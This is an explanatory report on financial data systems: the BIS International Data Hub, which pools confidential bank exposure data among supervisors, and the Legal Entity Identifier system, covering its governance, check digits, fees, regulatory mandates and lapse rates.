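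### From the bank to the BIS and back

The BIS has no authority over commercial banks, so the data reach it through governments:

1. The bank compiles figures for its whole group and sends them to its home supervisor, which has the legal power to collect them.
2. The supervisor checks the figures and sends them to the Hub over a secure channel.
3. The Hub's staff check that the data are accurate, complete and on time, and take up any problems with the supervisor.
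4. The Hub combines the data and sends standard reports to the participating supervisors.

The reports cover the links among the reporting banks and their exposures to important counterparties, countries and sectors. A supervisor who wants another country's raw data must make a separate request and get prior consent.

### The agreement behind the Hub

Supervisors usually collect data under laws that require them to keep it secret. Banks also worried about what would happen to the data once it left the country. GFMA, an association of financial industry groups, and the IIF asked the FSB to clarify who would use the data and how the FSB would protect it.

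The supervisors of the reporting banks settled these matters in a memorandum of understanding called the Multilateral Framework. Before joining, they assessed one another's confidentiality rules. The agreement restricts who may see the data and how they may use it. It is also based on reciprocity, which in such arrangements usually means that an authority must contribute data to receive any. The supervisors sit on a Hub Governance Group, in which each jurisdiction has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The BIS acts as their agent.

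Unanimity made the agreement safer to join, because no supervisor could lose control of its banks' data in a vote. It also lets any one of them block wider access, which has grown slowly:

- In April 2013, according to FSB (2013), only the participating national supervisors received reports. That June the FSB's secretariat described sharing with other kinds of authority as "work in progress".
- By 2017 the supervisors had agreed to share some information with the BIS, the FSB and the IMF, although this had been a key objective at the launch. Tissot and Bese Goksu reported that the parties were still working out the practical details.
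- By October 2023 the three bodies were receiving monitoring reports with aggregated data, according to Hsu.

The BIS describes the current rules on its website. Designated staff at the supervisors in the banks' home jurisdictions receive confidential reports. Designated staff at selected international institutions receive special reports "from time to time", but only if all of those supervisors approve and the data are aggregated enough to protect confidentiality. Nobody outside these agencies may have the data. These limits also apply to the BIS's own policy staff, even though the database is in their building, and to the IMF, which helped write the recommendations that led to the Hub.

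### Evidence of use

The best-documented use in a crisis predates the Hub. During the European debt crisis of the early 2010s, investors' fears of a Greek default spread to Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the banks in those countries. Hsu said the Senior Supervisors Group's report was then "the only way for authorities to see the whole picture" of exposures to these governments and banks. Hsu said this at a celebration of the Hub and did not describe any decision the report had changed.

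There is little evidence for the years since 2013. The IMF and FSB reported in 2022 that German authorities used data on systemically important institutions, along with several other sources, to measure how trouble could spread among banks and from banks to other financial firms. Some of this analysis used scenarios based on the COVID-19 pandemic. The example does not show how much the Hub's data contributed. Hsu listed subjects that the Hub's analysts had studied, including derivatives, collateral and currency mismatches, but did not mention the market turmoil of March 2020 or the bank failures of March 2023.

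Secrecy may explain part of this silence. Supervisors who acted on a Hub report could not publish it, and might not want to reveal that they had worried about a particular bank. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the Hub is worth its cost. Hsu argued that the main benefit comes less from the reports than from the "processes and interactions" needed to ask and answer questions. This is plausible, since the original table of insurers began with a telephone call between two agencies, but it is hard to test.

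### Gaps in the Hub's coverage

China, home to several of the world's largest banks, was not taking part as of October 2021, according to the IMF and FSB. Its banks can still appear in the Hub as counterparties of reporting banks, but supervisors elsewhere cannot see whom Chinese banks have lent to. Countries that host large foreign banks but have no reporting bank of their own get no reports, even if a foreign bank dominates their market.

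Insurers, hedge funds and other non-banks do not report either. Slides from a 2015 IMF conference set out a plan to include them, starting with the largest insurers. The FSB and its partners suspended that plan after insurance supervisors adopted a different approach to systemic risk. An insurer in AIG's position in 2008 would therefore appear in the Hub only through its dealings with the reporting banks. Those banks' reports would have revealed much of AIG's problem, since big banks were among its main customers, but not the protection it had sold to others.

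The pooled table can also miss a firm because each bank reports only 50 counterparties. If Firm X ranked 51st at every bank, it would not appear in the table, however large its combined total was. The FSB's 2011 paper suggested that supervisors could ask for figures on additional named firms in times of stress, but they would first have to know which firms to ask about.

The data also arrive with a delay. The FSB proposed that banks report their largest exposures weekly or monthly, within three days. Weekly reporting was still a target in 2021. On the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, a monthly report would have shown positions from the end of August. Balance sheet data were initially due ten weeks after the end of the quarter, and the target was later shortened to 50 days.

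Better technology would not remove the legal obstacles to wider sharing. A bank's report can identify counterparties that have no connection with any of the participating supervisors and never agreed to disclosure. In 2017 much of the country and sector data was already public in the United States, but other jurisdictions had stricter secrecy laws. In 2011 the FSB planned to propose a small group that would recommend which standardised figures to publish within a year of the launch. The BIS's public statistics pages now describe the Hub but contain no data from it.

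G20 statisticians have looked for ways to share other confidential data. The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics (2017) reported seven recommendations from a workshop on the subject. At another workshop four years later, participants agreed to investigate what was feasible.

Some central banks avoid the problem by keeping the data in their own countries. Buch (2021), then vice-president of Germany's central bank, described a research network whose members run similar analyses on their own banks' confidential data, for example on how banks respond to a sudden loss of funding. They then compare the results without exchanging datasets. This approach suits questions that researchers can specify in advance and answer one country at a time, so they would not have found Firm X this way unless someone had already thought to ask about it.

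## How the Legal Entity Identifier works

Any company, fund or public body in the world can register for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and anyone can look up the records free of charge, whereas the International Data Hub holds secret reports on a few dozen banks. A basic LEI record contains little more than a code, a name, two addresses and a registration number. More than 3.1 million codes were active in mid-2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026).

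The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, runs the system day to day. The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), a committee of public authorities, sets policy and oversees GLEIF. Organisations called LEI issuers check applicants and assign the codes.

### From the G20's request to a working system

G20 leaders called for a global code at their Cannes summit in November 2011, and gave the FSB until their next summit to recommend how to govern it. The FSB assembled an expert group of regulators, took advice from 34 people in the private sector and held a workshop in Basel. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the technical standard for the code, ISO 17442, on 30 May 2012. The FSB's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012) came out on 8 June with 35 recommendations, and the G20 endorsed it that month at Los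 Cabos, Mexico.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, needed codes sooner than that. Its rule required firms to report their swaps, a common type of derivative, from mid-2012 and to identify both parties in each report. In March 2012 the CFTC invited firms to apply to supply a temporary code, the CFTC Interim Compliance Identifier. The appointment would last two years, and the CFTC could end it on six months' notice if a different provider was chosen for the global system. To make the later switch easier, the CFTC planned to adopt whatever governance principles and data requirements the FSB settled on.

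The FSB wanted the global system to operate on its own by March 2013. The FSB's *Seeking views on matters regarding the jurisdiction for establishment* (August 2012) asked lawyers for free advice on which country should host the foundation. The FSB founded GLEIF on 26 June 2014, fifteen months after the target date, and contributed 50,000 Swiss francs of starting capital. GLEIF began to accredit new issuers and took charge of the technical standards in October 2015, about three years after issuers had started assigning codes.

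### The twenty characters

ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2019), the second edition of the standard, requires an LEI to have 18 capital letters or digits followed by two check digits. The ROC divides the 18 characters further. GLEIF's own LEI, 506700GE1G29325QX363, breaks down as follows.

| Position | GLEIF's code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5067 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code |
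| 5–6 | 00 | Reserved characters, set to zero |
| 7–18 | GE1G29325QX3 | Part specific to the entity |
| 19–20 | 63 | Check digits |

Each issuer has its own prefix, so two issuers cannot assign the same code by accident, even if they never consult each other. An entity can move to another issuer and keep its code, so the prefix does not reliably show who manages the record now. The prefix also does not identify the issuer in codes issued before 30 November 2012.

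The check digits catch typing errors. To test a code, a computer replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. In GLEIF's code, G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33, which gives a 25-digit number:

$$5067001614116293252633363 = 97 \times 52237130042436012913746 + 1$$

The remainder is 1, so the code passes. ISO warned in the first edition of its standard, *Financial services — Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2012), that a full code produces a number too large for a spreadsheet. The same division works in pieces, as in long division by hand, if the remainder from each piece goes in front of the next piece.

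| Digits to divide | Remainder after division by 97 |
|---|---|
| 506700161 | 0 |
| 0, then 4116293 | 1 |
| 1, then 252633363 | 1 |

If a clerk misreads the 1 in the ninth position as a 7, the code becomes 506700GE7G29325QX363. The first piece is unchanged and still leaves a remainder of 0. The second piece is now 4716293, which leaves 56. The third is 56252633363, which leaves 28, so the computer rejects the code.

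An issuer uses the same arithmetic to choose the check digits. It puts two zeros after the first 18 characters, converts the letters to numbers and divides by 97. For GLEIF's code the remainder is 35. The issuer subtracts this from 98 and writes the result, 63, in place of the zeros. This adds 63 to the number, and since 35 + 63 is 98, one more than 97, dividing the full code by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

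Because the divisor 97 is prime, the check catches any error that replaces one digit with another. Such an error changes the long number by a figure from 1 to 9 multiplied by a power of ten. That product is never divisible by 97, so the remainder always changes. The same is true if one letter replaces another. Confusing a letter with a digit, such as O with 0, changes the length of the number and can occasionally go undetected. About one in 97 random strings would also pass.

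The test shows only that a code is well formed. Anyone can invent 18 characters and calculate valid check digits for them, so a bank that receives an LEI from a customer still has to look it up.

### From application to published record

Only the entity itself, or someone with its explicit permission, may apply for a code. In 2012 some of the FSB's advisers worried that if third parties could register companies, the same company would end up with several codes and nobody would feel responsible for the data. The applicant can choose among issuers, some of which serve one country while others take customers from anywhere.

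The applicant supplies:

- its official name, with the name of the business register that lists it and its number there, if it has one
- the address of its headquarters, and its legal address and country
- its legal form, such as a limited company or a partnership, chosen from a standard list that ISO added to the record in 2019
- information about its parent companies

The issuer must check each entry against a reliable source before it publishes anything. For a Dutch manufacturer, it would look up the registration number in the Dutch business register and compare the name and address with those on the application. If a fund or trust has no entry in a public register, the issuer can use private legal documents. According to the ROC, this check causes the delay between the request for a code and its publication.

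The published record also includes the dates when the LEI was first assigned and the record was last updated. If the entity ceases to exist, the issuer adds the date, the reason, and the LEI of any entity that acquired it. GLEIF combines the issuers' records in one database, which has had a public search page since October 2015. The entity is supposed to confirm its record every year, for a further fee.

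GLEIF classed 87.9 percent of basic records as "fully corroborated" in the second quarter of 2026, up from 87.2 percent three quarters earlier. A record is fully corroborated when the issuer has found enough information in authoritative public sources to support what the entity supplied. For the remaining 12.1 percent, roughly 400,000 records, users have to rely more on what the entity supplied. These records are not necessarily wrong, since many funds and trusts do not have to file with a public register.

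Checking an entity's data against a public register is also less reliable when the register is inaccurate or out of date. The FSB's advisers found in 2012 that public sources were of mixed quality and timeliness. One proposed remedy was to hire commercial firms to clean the data by comparing several sources. The FSB accepted this only as a temporary measure, because such firms usually took no responsibility for errors and their work did not correct the register. The FSB made the entity responsible for its own data and the issuer responsible for making reasonable checks.

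GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report October 2025* (2025) gives other quality figures that look better than 87.9 percent, with scores of 99.99 for categories including validity, uniqueness and timeliness. Of the 3.1 million LEIs in the same report, 1.1 million have lapsed, meaning their yearly renewal is overdue. The timeliness score evidently measures something narrower than whether records are up to date, since it is almost perfect while more than a third of records are overdue for a check.

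### How outsiders correct errors

Anyone who thinks a record is wrong can challenge it through an online form. Under the procedure in GLEIF's *Challenge LEI and vLEI Data*, they can challenge a name, an address or a parent company, or the code itself if the entity has two LEIs or does not qualify for one. They can propose a correct value or explain the problem, and they attach a document, a link or a written explanation as evidence. GLEIF passes their name and email address to the issuer.

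The issuer then consults the entity, checks an authoritative source and decides whether to change the record. It aims to finish within ten business days. In October 2025 outsiders made 4,806 new challenges, and issuers closed 6,752, including some from earlier months. Challenges took eight days on average, and 5,416 of those closed, or 80 percent, led to an update.

So most people who use the procedure have found something that needs changing. The figures do not give an error rate for the whole database, because people challenge records that they use and have reason to doubt. In that month they challenged fewer than two records per thousand.

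The issuer that approved a record also decides any challenge to it. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2026) describes two new features for dissatisfied users. For 28 days after a decision, a challenger can rate it or resubmit the challenge with more evidence. The same issuer decides the resubmitted challenge, with no independent reviewer.

### Why the system has three layers

The FSB expected that regulators would have to make firms use the code, since voluntary attempts had failed. It worried that a supplier whose customers were required to buy a code could overcharge, restrict access, neglect the accuracy of the data or use its privileged access to sell other services. It therefore recommended a committee of public authorities with the power to approve budgets, remove directors of the central foundation and take back any responsibility the committee had delegated.

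The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC) decides questions of policy, such as who may have a code, while the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) writes the technical rules and accredits and monitors the organizations that issue codes. GLEIF answers to the ROC and, as a Swiss foundation, to the Swiss authority that supervises foundations. In 2018, authorities from 46 jurisdictions belonged to the ROC and another ten had observers, according to the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Thematic peer review on implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2018). Indonesia was the only FSB member without a representative.

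The FSB proposed local issuers rather than a single world registry. With local issuers, a country could have its own entry point to the system, and an issuer that lost contact with the rest could still serve its users for domestic transactions. One commenter at the Basel workshop pointed out that the operator of a single registry could protect it against technical failure by keeping copies of the database in several countries. Copies would not reassure a government that feared a registry in another country might one day deny it access.

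Local issuers can also work in the applicant's language, and they know the country's registers and legal forms. Each country could choose its own arrangement, such as a single government-run issuer or several private firms that compete on price.

By October 2025 there were 39 issuers. The largest in mid-2026 was the financial data company Bloomberg, which managed about 496,000 codes. Competition varies widely by country. GLEIF publishes a percentage for each market, which is higher where one issuer is more dominant.

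| Market | Concentration, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | 97.4% |
| United States | 81.8% |
| Netherlands | 78.2% |
| Ireland | 20.0% |
| Belgium | 16.4% |
| Luxembourg | 14.9% |

These figures show that competition has worked better in some markets than in others as a substitute for control by the ROC. They do not prove that anyone is overcharging, because an entity in a concentrated market can still apply to an issuer abroad that accepts it.

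Competition among issuers could even make the data worse, because applicants pay the issuers, and an applicant in a hurry may prefer an issuer that asks few questions. GLEIF's accreditation and monitoring are supposed to prevent issuers from competing in this way.

The layered design made it easier to replace an issuer. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in the second quarter of 2026, the records of about 2,200 entities moved to Financijska agencija, a newly accredited Croatian issuer, and the entities kept their codes. With a vendor's proprietary code, customers might have had to replace the code in every contract and database.

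### Who pays

Registrants fund the system through fees, and looking up the data is free. An entity pays its issuer when it gets a code and at each yearly check, and the issuer passes a fixed fee per LEI to GLEIF. The FSB wanted prices to cover costs without a profit, and allowed governments to pay the fees with public money.

GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* gives the cost of running the centre.

| Millions of US dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
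|---|---|---|
| Fees from issuers | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Staff | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Other operating expenses | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Net loss | 1.1 | 0.4 |

At the end of 2025, GLEIF had 65 employees and $11.4 million in reserves, enough to absorb losses of this size for years. Its fee income averages a little over $6 for each of the nearly 3 million active codes. The price of an LEI also has to cover the issuer's own work. GLEIF's accounts do not include the issuers' costs, or those of the banks and regulators that had to add the code to their systems.

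Issuers based in Europe supplied 81 percent of GLEIF's fees, and four of them supplied about half of that. The European issuers' customers come from all over the world, but GLEIF would lose a noticeable share of its fee income if one of the four left the system.

Charging entities for their own codes has two drawbacks. A manufacturer that needs an LEI for one currency contract pays every year, while banks, regulators and data companies use its record for free. The manufacturer has little reason to keep paying once the contract ends, and many entities let their codes lapse. GLEIF also earns more when more entities have codes, and one of its stated objectives for 2025 was to increase LEI volume. It therefore has a financial interest in arguing for new rules that require LEIs, though its arguments may be good.

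### The choices behind the code

The FSB asked for a "dumb" string of characters, containing no information about the entity. Many identifiers include details such as country or industry. Suppose a company's code began with NL because it was Dutch, and the company later moved its legal seat to Ireland. It would have to either change its code, which would break the link to its old contracts, or keep a misleading one. With the LEI, the issuer changes the country in the record and leaves the code alone. The disadvantage is that nobody can learn anything about a company from its code without access to the database.

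An entity may have only one LEI, and an issuer may never give that LEI to another entity, even after the first has closed. An analyst who finds a code in a ten-year-old contract can therefore still tell which entity signed it. The FSB warned that if entities had several codes, users would soon lose trust in the system. By October 2025 GLEIF had marked 6,255 LEIs as duplicates, about 0.2 percent of the total, including 15 new ones that month. There may be other duplicates that nobody has found.

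Giving each entity one code requires deciding what counts as an entity, and the law does not always give a clear answer. Some countries allow a fund to contain separate pools of assets, so that creditors of one pool have no claim on the others. The FSB's experts thought that such a pool should be able to have its own LEI. A foreign branch is not a legal entity, but some authorities would need to identify it separately if its bank failed. The FSB left this question to the ROC, and the system later began to collect data on foreign branches. The first ISO standard excluded natural persons. In September 2015 the ROC decided that individuals acting in a business capacity, such as sole traders, could have an LEI, and ISO included them in the 2019 edition.

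The FSB also wanted the record to be short. Its experts listed other items that might be useful, including each firm's industry and whether it belonged to a financial conglomerate. The FSB left these for later review because the entity would have to report each added item, and the issuer would have to verify it and keep it current.

Anyone may copy the data, republish them or build a commercial product on them. The alternative was to charge users a licence fee and restrict copying, as the data vendors did with their codes. A fee would have spread the cost among those who benefit, but it would not have worked if users could copy the data freely. The FSB also recommended that the central foundation hold or license any intellectual property, so that no supplier could stop the system by withdrawing its software.

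The most disputable choice was to create a new code when companies already had so many. An existing commercial code would have been quicker to introduce, because banks already had it in their systems. But requiring it would have given its owner the captive market that the FSB feared, unless the owner gave up its rights to the code. National registration numbers were public, but each covered one country, and many of the funds and trusts that trade in financial markets were not in the registers. The FSB decided to store the national number inside the LEI record, which made the system what it called a "registry of registries". As a result, firms had to maintain the LEI as well as their older codes.

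### Links to other codes

GLEIF deals with the older codes by publishing mapping files. These tables pair an LEI with the same entity's code in another system, or with the code for something the entity has issued or operates. GLEIF's *LEI Mapping* gives the dates of several of these files.

| Code | What it identifies | Mapping began | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIN | A security, such as a bond or share | April 2019 | Daily |
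| S&P Company ID | A company in a commercial database | October 2022 | Weekly |
| Market Identifier Code | A trading venue | November 2022 | Monthly |
| OpenCorporates ID | A company in a database of company records | April 2023 | Bi-weekly |
| QCC code | A company in the database of Qichacha, a Chinese information service | April 2025 | Monthly |

GLEIF also maps LEIs to the Business Identifier Code, which banks use in payment messages.

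Suppose a bank holds $20 million of a company's bonds and would lose another $30 million on derivatives if the company failed. The bond department records the bonds by ISIN, which identifies the bond, not its issuer. The derivatives department records the company by LEI. The two lists alone don't show that both amounts depend on the same company. With the mapping file, the bank can replace the ISIN with the issuer's LEI and add the two amounts to get $50 million.

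Mapping solves only part of the problem with Lehman. It links different codes for one legal entity, but a bank also needs the parent data to know which entities belong to the same group. A wrong pair in a mapping file can cause a computer to add one company's debts to another's without warning. GLEIF has a certification process for mappings that is meant to limit such errors.

Mapping files include only entities that have an LEI. When the OpenCorporates files began, A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that they covered more than half of all LEIs, and noted that some entities with LEIs are not in any official register. The share of a database's entities that have an LEI can be far lower. Qichacha's database has more than 500 million entities, according to GLEIF, and about 101,000 entities in China had an LEI in mid-2026.

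## Getting firms to register and renew

A company gets an LEI only if it applies for one and pays the fee, and most companies have never had a reason to. Regulators who wanted LEIs in their data had to give companies a reason. The European Union did so in January 2018 by barring investment firms from trading for corporate clients that had no LEI.

### The European Union's "no LEI, no trade" rule

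EU investment firms must report their trades to national regulators, who search the reports for market abuse. Under MiFIR, a regulation that took effect on 3 January 2018 as part of the MiFID II package, the reports must give the LEI of every client that is a legal person. Stock exchanges and other trading venues must also supply the LEI of each issuer whose securities trade on their systems.

The EU had no authority over many of these clients, so it put the obligation on their brokers. *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that an investment firm could not provide a service that required a trade report until it had the client's LEI, wherever the client was based. A Brazilian manufacturer that wanted to buy shares through a broker in Paris therefore needed an LEI, although no Brazilian rule required one.

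The slogan for this was "No LEI, no trade". Hamblin (2017), in *ESMA grants last-minute relief on LEI requirements under MiFID II*, reported that many investment firms and trading venues had complained that they could not get codes from all their clients in time. On 20 December 2017, two weeks before the start, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, gave way for six months. ESMA (2017) allowed two exceptions:

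- An investment firm could serve a client without a code if it first collected the documents it needed to apply for one on the client's behalf.
- A trading venue could report its own LEI in place of the missing code of an issuer from outside the EU.

The investment firm also had to apply for the client's code immediately and send its trade report once the code arrived, according to AIMA's *ESMA statement on client LEIs* (2017), a notice from a trade association for hedge funds. This moved the paperwork from the client, who might not care about the code, to the firm, which wanted the client's business. The exception for trading venues filled regulators' data with valid codes that identified the wrong company. Britain's market regulator, the FCA, had to amend a validation rule in its reporting system to accommodate the relief.

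The relief ended on schedule on 2 July 2018. ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) reported a significant increase in LEI coverage among both clients and issuers, but gave no figures. It also announced that national regulators would start to supervise compliance.

The Financial Stability Board said the number of codes worldwide "increased markedly" around the EU's deadlines. MiFID II contributed to the increase, as did the EU's revision of its derivatives reporting rules two months earlier. A company could use the same code for both, so the total does not show how many registrations each produced. Just over 1.4 million codes were active by the end of June 2019. A-Team Insight reported about 47,000 new registrations that quarter, down from 53,000 the quarter before.

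### India's lending rule

According to the Financial Stability Board, the Reserve Bank of India told banks to require an LEI from any corporate borrower whose loans and other credit exceeded a set threshold. The central bank records the codes in its register of large credits so that it can add up what one company or group owes to all its banks.

The number of codes in India grew by 12.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024, which GLEIF (2024) linked to a regulatory requirement. It grew by another 49.2 percent in 2025, according to GLEIF. By mid-2026 India had 369,301 active codes, more than any other country and about 35,000 more than the United States.

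GLEIF also attributes recent growth in Latvia and Lithuania to regulation. The number of codes grew almost as fast in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because local issuers had been looking for customers. But those two markets are small, with about 4,000 and 9,000 codes, so their growth does not show that sales efforts could bring in hundreds of thousands of companies.

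### The 2019 peer review

The most thorough study of adoption is the peer review that the Financial Stability Board published in May 2019. The reviewers sent a questionnaire to the board's member governments, collected information from international standard-setters, asked for public comments and met market participants in London. They had a stake in the code's success, because the board had founded GLEIF and the team's chairman came from the US derivatives regulator, which had ordered firms to use the code. The review also left out GLEIF's governance.

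Coverage looked excellent or negligible depending on the measure.

| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| New derivatives trades by value, reporting firm has an LEI | 96–100% in all 16 jurisdictions with data |
| New derivatives trades by value, other party has an LEI | 96–100% in 11 of the 16, under 50% in Mexico |
| Securities by value, issuer has an LEI | About 78% on average |
| Eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the United States | 2–7% |
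| Eligible entities in Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland | 0.2–2% |
| Eligible entities in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey | Under 0.1% |

The percentages are compatible because a few large companies account for most of the money. In preliminary data on bank loans from nine EU countries, the 7 percent of borrowers with an LEI owed 48 percent of the total. The average borrower with an LEI therefore owed about twelve times as much as the average borrower without one.

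Coverage by value can be enough for a regulator who wants to know how much risk is in the derivatives market, but untangling the next collapse like Lehman's also requires identifying a group's obscure subsidiaries. Every global systemically important bank had an LEI for its parent company, but not necessarily for all its subsidiaries. Of the 1,261 national banks and savings associations under one US supervisor, 330 had an LEI.

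The review counted 101 rules that mentioned the LEI, of which 49 required some or all of the entities they covered to have one. The other rules made the code optional or asked for it only from entities that already had it, so they gave companies without a code no reason to get one. Regulators had various reasons for not requiring the code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to spare companies the burden, the Federal Reserve already had its own, more comprehensive identifier, and South Korea lacked the legal power to impose the code on some types of entity.

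According to the review, the pattern of registrations "strongly suggests" that regulation drove adoption. Part of this evidence is weak, because places with large financial markets tend to have both more LEI rules and more companies that trade. The increases around the EU's deadlines are harder to explain without the rules.

Governments were mostly pleased with the results. Fourteen respondents, including the EU authorities, reported better data or analysis, while Australia and Mexico reported no improvement. Only the EU, some of its members and the United States reported lower costs.

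### Why so many codes lapse

The number of active codes more than doubled between mid-2019 and mid-2026, to 3,106,013. According to GLEIF, only 1,926,977 of them (62 percent) were current, and the other 1.18 million had lapsed.

A rule that makes a company register does not necessarily make it renew. A broker or bank may check for an LEI when it takes on a client and never look at the record again. If the registration lapses, the code still identifies the company, but the record goes out of date. If the company changes its name, someone may search for the new name, find nothing and register the company again, giving it two codes. After a merger, users may not know which code remains in use. Outsiders can report an error, but an LEI issuer generally cannot correct a record without the company's agreement.

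GLEIF also publishes a renewal rate, which was 57.1 percent in mid-2026. It is lower than the 62 percent because a new code is not due for renewal until its second year. Companies registered 361,173 codes in the year to June 2026. Subtracting these from both the current codes and the total gives nearly the same rate:

$$\frac{1{,}926{,}977 - 361{,}173}{3{,}106{,}013 - 361{,}173} = 57.0\%$$

The renewal rate appears to be the share of all codes more than a year old that are current. A code that its owner abandoned in 2016 would still lower the rate in 2026. The rate therefore does not measure what share of the companies due to renew this year did so.

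Renewal rates vary widely between countries. The table compares rates from the 2019 peer review with GLEIF's latest figures. For Russia and China, GLEIF gives the percentage not renewed, so the table shows 100 minus that figure.

| Country | January 2019 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92% | 89.8% |
| India | 93% | 78.5% |
| Germany | 76% | 74.4% |
| Russia | 53% | 28.6% |
| China | 57% | 2.2% |

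Japan and China suggest that mandates and prices don't fully explain whether firms register and renew. In 2019 neither country required companies to get an LEI, and Chinese companies paid nothing for theirs. Japan expected firms to keep their information up to date, according to the Financial Stability Board, although its rules did not mention yearly renewal. Japan has only about 13,000 codes, and most of the holders probably use them regularly for derivatives. China has about 101,000. Chinese customs accepted the LEI as one of several company identifiers, so an exporter could have taken a free code and never needed it again.

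That might explain China's 57 percent in 2019, but not the collapse since then. GLEIF's report does not give a reason for the collapse. A single issuer manages nearly all of China's codes, so a change in its fees or procedures could have stopped renewals across the country. This is a guess, and no published evidence confirms it.

India's high renewal rate is easier to explain, because a large borrower needs its bank to keep lending to it. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated from April 2026 data that 15 percent of operating companies' codes in India had lapsed, compared with 55 percent in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States. India's lapse rate is also lower because many of its codes are new and have not yet had time to lapse.

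The British figure is striking because the United Kingdom was in the EU when "no LEI, no trade" began. But while ESMA required investment firms and the parties to derivatives contracts to renew their own codes, it did not require investment firms to check that their clients had renewed theirs. The Financial Stability Board found in 2019 that fewer than 1 percent of the codes in EU derivatives reports had lapsed. This is the best available evidence that a duty to renew works, though it somewhat overstates the effect, because a company that still appears in new reports is more likely to need its code than one that has stopped trading.

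### The holder pays and others benefit

When a foreign company that borrows from Italian banks gets an LEI, the company pays for the code, but the central bank and the lenders get better data. Before the LEI, Italy's central credit register identified foreign borrowers by name and country. This caused the same kinds of matching errors as Lehman's company names, so the register could understate how much Italian banks had lent to a borrower. The LEI reduced these errors, according to the Financial Stability Board.

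Suppose, with invented figures, that a renewal costs a company $60, and that the current record saves 30 banks and regulators $5 each a year. Together they save $150, which is $90 more than the renewal costs. But a company with no further use for the code will still let it lapse, and none of the 30 would pay the $60 alone to save $5.

A shared code is of little use until most firms use it. This problem held back earlier attempts and still affects registration. The peer review concluded that too few firms had a code for voluntary registration to take over from regulation. A large international bank told the reviewers that 69 percent of its European customers had a code, compared with 29 percent of its American customers and 4 percent of those in the Asia-Pacific region.

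National company numbers further weaken the incentive to get an LEI. They are often free, and a company that does business only at home gains little from a second number. Switzerland considered adopting the LEI for all companies and decided against it, partly because its own number costs nothing and many users had built systems around it. None of the governments in the review planned to make every eligible company register.

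### Attempts to raise renewal

Issuers have already lowered their fees a lot. In May 2016 the three largest charged between $103 and $159 for a renewal, and by 2019 companies in almost every country could renew for $50 or less. Lower fees have not been enough to keep many firms renewing. More than half of American codes had lapsed as of August 2026, according to *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026), a study by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that audits registers. China's codes are free, and an even larger share of them had lapsed. Thirteen respondents to the peer review called cost a barrier, and ten said it was not one. Firms also have to spend time on the paperwork. By a US estimate, reporting a company's details and its parents takes two hours, which can cost a small firm more than the renewal fee.

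The Financial Stability Board suggested that banks and business registers could take over some of the checking. Banks already verify their customers' identities to comply with anti-money-laundering laws, and LEI issuers then check much of the same information again. GLEIF appoints partners, called validation agents, to do this. In September 2026 it appointed eMudhra, which will use its existing customer checks to help organisations get and maintain LEIs (Macdonald, 2026, *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*). It is too early to tell whether this will increase renewals.

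Two financial trade associations proposed instead that regulators let banks rely on the issuers' checks. A company with a current LEI could then open an account faster, so it would get something for its fee. Regulators would have to accept the risk that the issuers' checks are worse than the banks' own. Issuers have not fully confirmed the details in public sources for about one record in eight.

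Governments can also make renewal compulsory. In 2019, 12 jurisdictions did so for at least some uses, counting EU members separately. Enforcing this is difficult because refusing to trade with a company over an overdue fee may seem out of proportion when its old code still identifies it. Some European regulators raised proportionality as a concern.

### The US Financial Data Transparency Act

American financial regulators collect data under many different codes. The Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, required nine federal agencies to agree on common standards, including an identifier for legal entities that anyone can use and copy freely. In August 2024 the agencies proposed the LEI for companies and the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI) for securities such as shares and bonds.

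The final rule, *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (Federal Register, 2026), summarises the more than 150 comments that followed. Some commenters objected that the LEI could not be "open" if companies had to pay a foreign foundation for it every year. The agencies answered that the law's definition of an open licence concerns the data, which are free to copy and publish, even though the entity pays for its own registration. They put the fee in the United States at roughly $50 to $100 a year. Cities and states that issue bonds objected that the federal government had no constitutional right to impose reporting standards on them. The agencies left the standards for municipal bonds to the SEC's own rule.

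The fight over FIGI was harder. American markets mostly identify securities by CUSIP numbers, whose owner restricts their use through licences. Supporters of FIGI argued that an open code would free small firms from these licences and end a monopoly. Its opponents made several arguments:

- Firms would still need CUSIP numbers to trade and settle, so they would have to run two systems and match every security between them.
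- One security can have several FIGIs, because the system assigns separate codes for different exchanges and countries.
- For some securities, the free data do not say exactly which security a code refers to, so users would have to buy more data.
- Bloomberg, which sells financial data, developed FIGI and might gain an advantage over its competitors, although an independent standards body now owns the code.

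The agencies kept the LEI but dropped FIGI and adopted no common code for individual securities, which leaves CUSIP's position unchanged. The law helps explain the difference, because it required an open identifier for legal entities but required other standards to be open only "to the extent practicable". The LEI also had no single licensed rival as dominant as CUSIP.

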